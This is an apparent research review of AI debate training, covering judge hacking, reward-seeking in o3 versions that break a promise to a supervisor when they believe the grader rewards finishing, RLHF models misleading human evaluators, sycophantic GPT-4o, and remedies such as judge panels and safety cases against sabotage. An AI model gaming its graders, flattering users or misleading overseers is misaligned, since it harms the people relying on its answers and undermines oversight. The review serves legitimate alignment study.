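In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. They used QuALITY questions and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, labelled the prover's subclaims true or false.

These labels replaced a verdict. The estimator learned directly from them, with a penalty of (y − p)² for giving probability p to a subclaim whose label y was 1 if true and 0 if false. An estimator that always gives 50% has a penalty of 0.25. The prover's reward also came from the labels, and was meant to encourage it to find the estimator's mistakes and reach correct answers. Neither had to persuade a weak judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about judge hacking.

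The measurements suggest that the agents behaved much as they did before training and hadn't really settled on a strategy. The abstract, however, states that they settled on degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, so the prover hardly changed, and its average reward was usually negative or near zero. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

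Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn from gradual changes to their weights, and they argue that the problem isn't just scale. They may be right, because the protocol's guarantee can shrink to a tiny advantage for honesty, which would be hard to learn from noisy rewards. But the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. The models were small, the debates were short, and the labels were noisy. The prover's weights changed only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gave it about 20 updates. The experiment also didn't include arguments designed to hide a flaw, so it didn't test the protocol's main purpose.

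### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Source of the reward | Weaker judge | Weaker judge, or one equal to the debaters | Labels from stronger models |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or a few hundred words | Critic gives probabilities |
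| Proposer | Improved, then levelled off | Improved | Hardly changed |
| Verdicts | Fairly steady | Much worse with the weak judge | No judge to persuade |

The first two experiments disagree less than their main results suggest. Both teams found that a critic allowed to write at length learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues then limited the critic's length and got their main results with that limit in place. Their standard judge was also better suited to its task, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. When they weakened it, their critic began to bluff much like the one in the Qwen experiment.

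The proposer's results are harder to explain. In DeepMind's runs without word limits, its accuracy collapsed, while in the Qwen experiment it kept rising despite the critic's success. The difference may come from how completely the critic won. Suppose each of the judge's eight votes has a 2% chance of going to a correct solution. If the votes are independent, the solution gets no votes in about 85% of debates (0.98⁸), and in about half of all groups of four such solutions, none gets a vote. All four then have the same reward, so the proposer learns nothing from that group. Meanwhile, the same weights keep learning to write critiques, which might damage the proposer's skills. The proposer can learn more when the critic wins most debates but not nearly all of them.

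The choice of problems may also matter. Kenton and colleagues argue that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and that the experiment's developers had to handicap it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, some of the increase in accuracy may have come from learning to reason within that limit, which is easier than learning new mathematics. The runs also seem to have been short, at around 100 updates, so accuracy without an opponent might have started to fall later, as it did at DeepMind.

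### What training leaves in the model

A debater might be trying to solve the problem or to satisfy whoever scores the solution. Both aims lead to the same answer on most problems, so accuracy doesn't show which one the debater has. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. They studied ordinary reinforcement learning, not debate, but debate training also rewards a model for satisfying a grader.

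Researchers tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred double ones. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. If both copies write what their grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'. The documents had to include the users' opposing preference because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

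The researchers measured the difference between the copies as

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

R₁ is how often a behaviour occurs when the grader is said to prefer it, and R₂ is how often it occurs when the other party is said to prefer it. The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or company leadership. It identified the right party in most cases but was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

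They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

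A test of honesty gave a more striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. The invented documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
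|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise rose about 68-fold when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, while the early version's only doubled. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. The late version still kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, so its honesty had come to depend on what it thought would score well rather than simply declining.

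Training a model specifically to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In one comparison of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, forum user vigji (2026) failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

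Debate gives a model more reason than usual to think about its grader. In the DeepMind runs, the prompt said that the proposer had to convince a judge, which might be less capable than the proposer. The judge is part of the game, so thinking about it is not in itself a sign of trouble. It is unclear whether the model keeps thinking about a judge when a user asks for an answer and no judge is present. Kenton and colleagues didn't measure this, and it can't be inferred from their finding that accuracy held up.

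Training can spread a trait that it doesn't reward if the trait tends to accompany rewarded behaviour. Soubki and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation of a simple policy. The habit of thinking about the grader could spread in the same way, and it may also raise the score directly.

Variety in training could add to this. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at first. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 training updates. If they all use one kind of task, a shortcut that works only on that task can benefit from all 1,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such shortcut can benefit from only 10, while working out what the grader rewards can still benefit from all 1,000. Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed the framework, which Apollo Research published in December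 2026, so that researchers could test arguments about why traits spread by measuring the training pressures behind them. They didn't train on debate verdicts either.

One of DeepMind's side experiments suggests that something similar could happen with a frozen judge. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the policy trained on the judge's votes lost much less of its ability to earn reward on them. The researchers' explanation is that mathematical skills are often specific to a kind of question, while the judge's weaknesses are much the same on all of them. More varied problems would therefore not necessarily stop a debater from learning to please the judge if the same judge decides every debate.

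## How human judges respond to arguments optimized for approval

Models supplied the rewards in the debate training runs of 2026, including those by Kenton and colleagues. People decide court cases, and Yudkowsky's prediction that a hard enough search will defeat a judge was also about people. A person might notice a trick that fools a small model, or fall for one that a model would ignore.

Researchers have mostly either optimized a model for human approval without giving it an opponent, or asked people to judge between two sides without training AI debaters on their verdicts.

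### More convincing but no more correct

Many chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's ratings supplies the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model more correct or only more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

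For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the responses of two models. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings for the programs, so they imitated a human evaluator. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

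People then judged the models' answers, from before and after training, to 250 questions from each task. The 35 people who judged the reading answers could consult the story but had only three minutes to decide. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

| | Reading, Khan and colleagues' verdicts | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
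|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, so the arguments had mainly become more persuasive. In the first column, the evaluators ended up being right less than half the time.

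The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, and its wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator thought of. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

The human evaluators' decisions never affected the training. The models learned to satisfy substitutes for people, and the evaluators made mistakes similar to those of the substitutes. This suggests that a debater trained against a model judge could also learn tricks that work on people, even if it has never argued before a human judge.

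### A dispute over the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious problems in the code for the reading experiment. The code cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the questions no longer had a clear answer, and it never gave the reward model the story. When Chandna et al. reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

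Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full story, a newer model and a requirement to give reasons before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall. They counted only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking, so a model that became more convincing without becoming more accurate would have passed their test.

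*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defended shortening the texts by saying that many developers do this to save computing power. They said they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

Hiding the story from the reward model is a reasonable way to study a poorly informed judge, and many debate experiments do the same. Cutting the story for the model being trained is harder to defend, because a model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by being convincing. The reading results therefore probably exaggerate the danger on questions the model can answer, though they may be a better guide to those it can't.

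The programming result is more secure, though about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they didn't repeat any of the tests on people.

### Selecting replies that change opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used people's responses to make models more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that tried to change their minds. The researchers also used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

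The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model to predict how a reply would affect someone's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n sampling with a model of the audience as the judge, much like a law firm testing its arguments on simulated jurors. By the standard formula, choosing the best of 12 replies gives a KL divergence of at most about 1.6 from the model's usual output. Over an average conversation of seven replies, the total is at most about 11, similar to the largest search by Gao and colleagues.

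With two open models, the selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, it moved opinions by only about 0.6 points more. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't clearly make them more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompts telling models to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but with one version of GPT-4o these prompts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

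The number of claims seems to have mattered more for persuasion than whether they were false. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Each additional claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and models that made many claims also tended to make more mistakes. This resembles the pattern Soubki and colleagues described, in which a trait spreads because it accompanies rewarded behaviour.

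An opponent would probably help judges, since many of the false claims were easy to check. But the most persuasive conversations contained about 22 claims each, and a critic limited to 150 words couldn't answer many of them. Competitive school debaters found that speaking fast also let them make more claims than an opponent could answer.

These models were all from 2025 or earlier. The researchers trained the reward model on people's responses only once and didn't collect reactions to the selected replies for another round of training, so the persuader couldn't improve based on which replies had worked.

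### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can favour agreeable responses, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and said the model's memory of earlier conversations had also contributed in some cases.

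OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. The user test was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that now influenced the reward. If training has made a model better at earning approval, a second measure of approval will look good whether or not the model has improved.

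The episode also shows that people don't always stay fooled. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release, after looking at early use and feedback. People may give a single flattering reply a thumbs-up but notice the pattern once they see many. A juror who hears one case is more like someone rating a single reply.

Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the reading experiment, but they accept that optimizing for users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on the ratings of paid evaluators, who are supposed to judge quality. A debate judge would also be supposed to judge quality, but could still make some of the same mistakes as users.

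### Human advocates in a debate with known answers

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment closer to a courtroom, because most of the debaters were people. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team. The questions again came from QuALITY, with the stories hidden from the judges.

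Judges were right in 84% of debates but 74% of consultancies. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so poorly that judges were more accurate when it was dishonest than when it was honest.

The participants also had reasons to improve. A debater's score was log₂ p, where p was the probability the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so doubling p added one point. Leaderboards ranked the debaters, and everyone learned the correct answer after each debate. The experiment was therefore a small human version of training on verdicts, but 154 debates over several months provided far less practice than a model gets.

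The judges could also learn, unlike a frozen judge. Nobody told them to punish lies heavily, but they usually ruled against a debater whose lie was exposed. This helped keep debaters honest, though one honest debater still chose to lie.

Many of the remaining errors looked fixable. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't used the evidence well, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Michael and colleagues therefore hoped that more skilled debaters would make verdicts more accurate. They also warned that their debaters might have missed strong dishonest strategies that would take more optimization pressure to find.

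The comparison with consultancy isn't perfectly controlled. The researchers introduced consultancy partway through, and the mix of participants changed over time.

### When people start with the wrong answer

The judges in that study had no prior opinion about the stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a harder subject, factual claims about COVID-19, and recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. About half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it after hearing a consultant argue for the wrong one. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for sceptics.

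The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as quantum computers and synthetic embryos. The researchers first asked participants about the general topic, so that roughly half of each group began with a correct belief and half with a false one. For example, someone who believed nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft would tend to accept a false account of American policy on supersonic flights. Of the 507 participants across five conditions, only 92 were in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy.

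Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. With a consultant, 16 of 80 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose more with a consultant, from 57% to 73%, than in debate, where it rose from 58% to 68%.

The improvement in debate is good evidence that people can correct false beliefs, but the final accuracy of 57.6% isn't impressive. If 92 people guessed at random between two answers, their accuracy would be at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The difference between 57.6% in debate and 48.8% in consultancy is also small enough to be due to chance.

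These accuracies give a rough idea of what human verdicts would reward. By the earlier formula, 2a − 1, being right would have increased a debater's chance of winning by these amounts:

| Study | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 48 points | 68 points |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 60 points | 56 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 20 points | 40 points |
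| Carro and colleagues | −3 points | 15 points |

The formula applies to consultancy when half of the consultants defend the right answer, which was nearly true in all these studies. A signal of 15 points could still train a debater in the right direction if the judges' mistakes were random. The mistakes probably weren't random, because people who start with the same false belief are likely to make the same mistakes.

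### People and model judges compared

Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates. The table shows each judge's accuracy before and after reading a debate, when the judge had not been told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
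| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models do not, which is a claim about improvement rather than accuracy. Most of the models were much more accurate than people both before and after the debate. They probably had many of the facts already, so there was less to correct. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's large decline were statistically significant.

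For a closer comparison, the researchers instructed models to hold correct or false beliefs. When told to hold false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. People with false beliefs improved from 20% to 44%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned belief and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that stuck to its belief may have been following the first instruction.

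Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result for models. Models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after debate, compared with 70.1% for real people. It isn't yet clear whether people or models make better judges of ordinary debates.

### Has anyone trained debaters on human verdicts?

No published study appears to have trained AI debaters by reinforcement learning on human verdicts. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work lists three experiments that trained debaters, all with model judges: the preference tuning by Arnesen and colleagues, the Qwen experiment by Wells and colleagues, and Google DeepMind's experiment. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, because they tuned their judge on human verdicts.

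The other studies differ in how far they optimized anything against people:

| Study | Role of human judgments | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Trained or inspired the reward; new people tested the result | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Trained a reward model once, which then chose replies to new people | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | User ratings were one of several reward signals | No |
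| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters learned informally from verdicts over several months | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues; Carro and colleagues | Measured accuracy only | Yes |

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers trained a "sneaky" model to write convincing wrong solutions, and tested human contractors on solutions from different rounds of training. But the reward came from a verifier model, not from the contractors. The verifier also learned between rounds, and as it improved, the sneaky model needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that fooled it.

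Collecting human verdicts for training would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Rahman and colleagues' participants took about 11 minutes per debate. At that rate, the roughly 51,000 verdicts in a small DeepMind run would take about 9,400 hours. That would cost about £160,000 with one vote per debate, or £1.3 million with eight, at the £16.93 an hour that Carro and colleagues paid in their main debate condition. Hackenburg and colleagues have already run a study comparable in size to the one-vote version, with more than 91,000 conversations averaging about nine minutes each.

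Training on human verdicts would also be slow, because each update has to wait for verdicts on the latest debates. With 512 people available at all times, 100 updates would take at least 18 hours of judging. A developer would more likely train a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested. The debaters would then learn to satisfy the predictor, as in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. Only fresh human verdicts during training could show whether people were still judging correctly.

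## Ways to limit the pressure on a judge

A trial lawyer usually faces a new jury each time, while a debater trained against a frozen judge can keep using whatever has worked. Developers could reduce the resulting pressure on the judge by changing the judge, changing the debate rules or limiting the training, but none of these would remove it entirely.

### New judges and panels

A lawyer's knowledge of one jury is less useful with the next, but it still helps because most jurors share some weaknesses. Replacing a frozen judge partway through training, or combining the votes of several judges, would likewise help only with errors the judges don't share.

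Model judges seem to share many errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The model judged its own answers without a key, and Zhou tuned it to prefer the ones it accepted. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other models then judged the wrong answers from before and after tuning:

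| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the 4-billion Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

If the three panel members had erred independently, they would have agreed on about 47% of the wrong answers after tuning (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92), but they agreed on 55%. Zhou's explanation is that all three respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible-looking one gains votes from the whole panel.

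Training against the panel's verdicts didn't help either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with an ensemble of judges. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

A panel can also pass on to a model a doubt about a whole subject that its judges share. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a Llama model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, when asked new questions about former capitals it had known, the model refused to name 98% of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right,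 so it hadn't forgotten them. Training with a majority vote of five judges did about as much damage, because the judges had the same doubt.

A judge's mistakes about individual answers did much less harm in these experiments. When a judge rewarded particular wrong answers, the model memorized them, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

Choosing a better judge helps more than adding judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against frozen judges, with no opponent. Late in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 99% of the smaller model's wrong answers, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47%. But size isn't a reliable guide across model families, since a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89%. Even the best judge missed simple errors, accepting a solution that correctly worked out three numbers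 and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one worked far better than a panel. When Zhou did this, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance can't exceed its own error rate. But it also rejects right answers it can't find for itself. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone, and this method would reject nearly every answer to those. It might still work for a single disputed step that the judge can check unaided.

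### Retraining and spot checks

Developers could also retrain the judge on recent debates, so that newly discovered tricks stop working. The closest evidence comes from training without an opponent. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) alternated between training a small policy and retraining its reward model. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger model replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions.

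When the reward model was trained only once, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of around 200, but it held up at the same distance when the reward model was retrained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Keeping the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest ones.

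Retraining the judge didn't reliably repair the policy. Some policies that had learned to exploit an early reward model never recovered, even with a better one. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest, but in debate this would also discard what the critic had learned about refuting lies.

Retraining also can't correct errors in the labels. If people find a false argument convincing, a judge retrained on their verdicts will learn to accept it. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than reward-model updates as AI systems improve, because a more capable policy also provides a more capable critic. They didn't compare the two experimentally.

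Human spot checks are cheaper than human judgment of every debate. Checking 1% of a run like the one by Wells and colleagues, which had about 51,000 debates, would take about 94 hours at 11 minutes a debate. But if the checks are to change what training rewards, they have to count heavily. Suppose a trick always fools the model judge, while a sound argument wins 70% of the time. People check 1% of debates, always decide correctly, and fine a debater F for using the trick. The average rewards are then:

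- trick: 0.99 − 0.01F
- sound argument: 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.703

The trick stops raising a debater's expected reward only when the fine F reaches about 29 times the reward for a win. A fine that large would heavily penalize an honest debater each time a check was mistaken, and would make the reward noisy because it applies so rarely.

Checks used only for monitoring avoid this problem but can miss a narrow failure. Questions about former states made up 17 of the 750 in Yue and Vance's training set. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of them on average, and about one sample in ten would contain none.

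### Rules of evidence

Courts can't find jurors without weaknesses, so they restrict what jurors hear. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested this as a model for AI debate. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally allow relevant evidence, though many of the rules are exceptions. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Under Rule 403, a court may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. O'Keefe proposed either training debaters not to make arguments of the excluded kinds or having a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate.

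A commenter doubted that such rules had evolved toward truth, because they might have come to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them might have been wrong about which evidence misleads juries. O'Keefe replied that the rules' stated aim is to find the truth, and that the law mostly pursues its other aims elsewhere, for example through time limits on lawsuits. Some of the rules do serve other aims, such as the privilege that keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer confidential.

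This reply covers the purpose of the rules, but not whether they work. Courts rarely learn which verdicts were wrong, so they have little evidence for correcting a mistaken rule. AI developers, by contrast, can test an exclusion on questions with known answers and see whether verdicts improve.

Debaters would also adapt to a rule that excludes material much faster than lawyers do. Training rewards any winning tactic the rule still allows, and debaters can learn to exploit a mediator's mistakes as they can a judge's. DeepMind's word limits, which worked somewhat like Rule 403's exclusion of time-wasting evidence, still let the critic use quibbles and emphatic formatting.

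### Penalties and final statements

Wells and colleagues, whose critic learned to condemn every solution, suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. But someone has to decide whether the proposer is right. If the same judge decides, the penalty works only if that judge upholds complaints about spurious critiques more often than complaints about sound ones.

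For example, suppose spurious critiques win 90% of debates and sound ones win 60%. The judge upholds complaints against 50% of the spurious critiques and 20% of the sound ones. For sound critiques to pay better, the penalty has to be larger than

(0.9 − 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 1

or more than the reward for a whole win. If the judge upheld both kinds of complaint equally often, no penalty would be large enough. The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious.

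Their other suggestion was to have both debaters write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic no longer has the last word. This is easier to get right because it doesn't require another judgment, but it solves less of the problem. The critic would still win only when the judge rejected the solution, and it could still pretend to agree and then condemn the solution in a final statement that the proposer hadn't seen. Wells and colleagues weren't sure whether such patches would eventually make debate robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

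### Limiting how far training goes

A more general approach is to penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model, whatever it has learned. The adjusted reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Under this reward, the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β).

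The earlier trick appears in 1 argument in 1,000 and always fools the judge. The table shows how common it would be under the best possible policy if all other arguments won half the time.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Final share of arguments using the trick (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| No penalty | 100% |

A strong enough penalty keeps the trick rare, but it would hold a sound method to exactly the same share if that method started out equally rare and won just as often. The penalty therefore makes training safer by limiting how much the debaters can learn, and a developer without true answers can't easily tell which β best balances safety against learning. Yue and Vance's models lost their former capitals despite a penalty of this kind.

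Early stopping involves a similar trade-off. It works well if the developer knows when accuracy peaks, but finding the peak usually takes an answer key. Other warning signs are unreliable. In the DeepMind runs with a weakened judge, the judge's responses got shorter under every protocol, including the one where its verdicts held up best. Wang found that in 33 of 42 runs, the judge was accepting many more wrong answers before accuracy on the training problems peaked. Stopping at the first clear sign of exploitation in those runs would have missed later gains in accuracy, although much of that gain came from the model giving its most likely answer more consistently.

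A developer could choose a stopping point using a separate set of questions with known answers, but accuracy on mathematics may not peak at the same time as accuracy on open-ended research. An overall score can also hide failures in particular subjects. Refusals by Yue and Vance's models were concentrated in certain subjects, even though these models refused about as many questions they could answer as models trained with equally strict random rejections did.

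### Using debate only on finished models

Developers could use debate only to check the answers of finished models, rather than training on the verdicts. As in a trial, the verdict wouldn't change the debaters, so a trick that won one debate wouldn't become more common.

But if a developer skipped training on the verdicts, nothing would reward the proposer for giving answers that survive criticism, which is how debate is supposed to produce honesty. The critic also wouldn't get practice at exposing the proposer's newest tricks. Kenton and colleagues found that debate's main benefit appeared over the course of training, so the developer would probably lose much of it.

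Some of the pressure can also return if a developer generates many answers and keeps the one that wins its debate, because this favours answers that fool the judge. Zhou found convincing errors of the same kind in programming and competition mathematics under best-of-n selection, without any training. A finished model may also have learned during other training to please graders, as the later versions of o3 seem to have done.

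### A safety case for debate training

Since no remedy removes every error, developers who train on verdicts need a reason to think the remaining errors are tolerable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines such an argument. In a safety case, a developer presents reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. Developers send it questions, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research.

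Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as they can.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small once the agent is in use.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim requires good human input. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out but worry about systematic ones, both in people's judgments and in the model that imitates those judgments during training. They suggest testing people on questions with known answers, and perhaps letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge, much as a lawyer objects to evidence. They also leave out questions involving value judgments, where they expect more bias. They consider good human input one of the hardest parts of their argument.

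For the third claim, they propose to keep training the agent while it works. The developers would continue to use debates to evaluate its answers and actions, and would update its weights at regular intervals. This would continue to reward honesty, but it would also keep the judge under pressure for as long as the agent was in use.

Continued training is enough only when the stakes are low, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues express the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, as growing no faster than

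ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most harm one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate that remains even when the debaters play well. The first term covers mistakes that further training corrects. With 100 times as many decisions, it grows only tenfold. The second covers mistakes the reward never catches, and it grows a hundredfold. More training doesn't reduce it, so ρ and ε′ both have to be small. A criminal court couldn't meet this condition, because a single wrong verdict can send an innocent person to prison.

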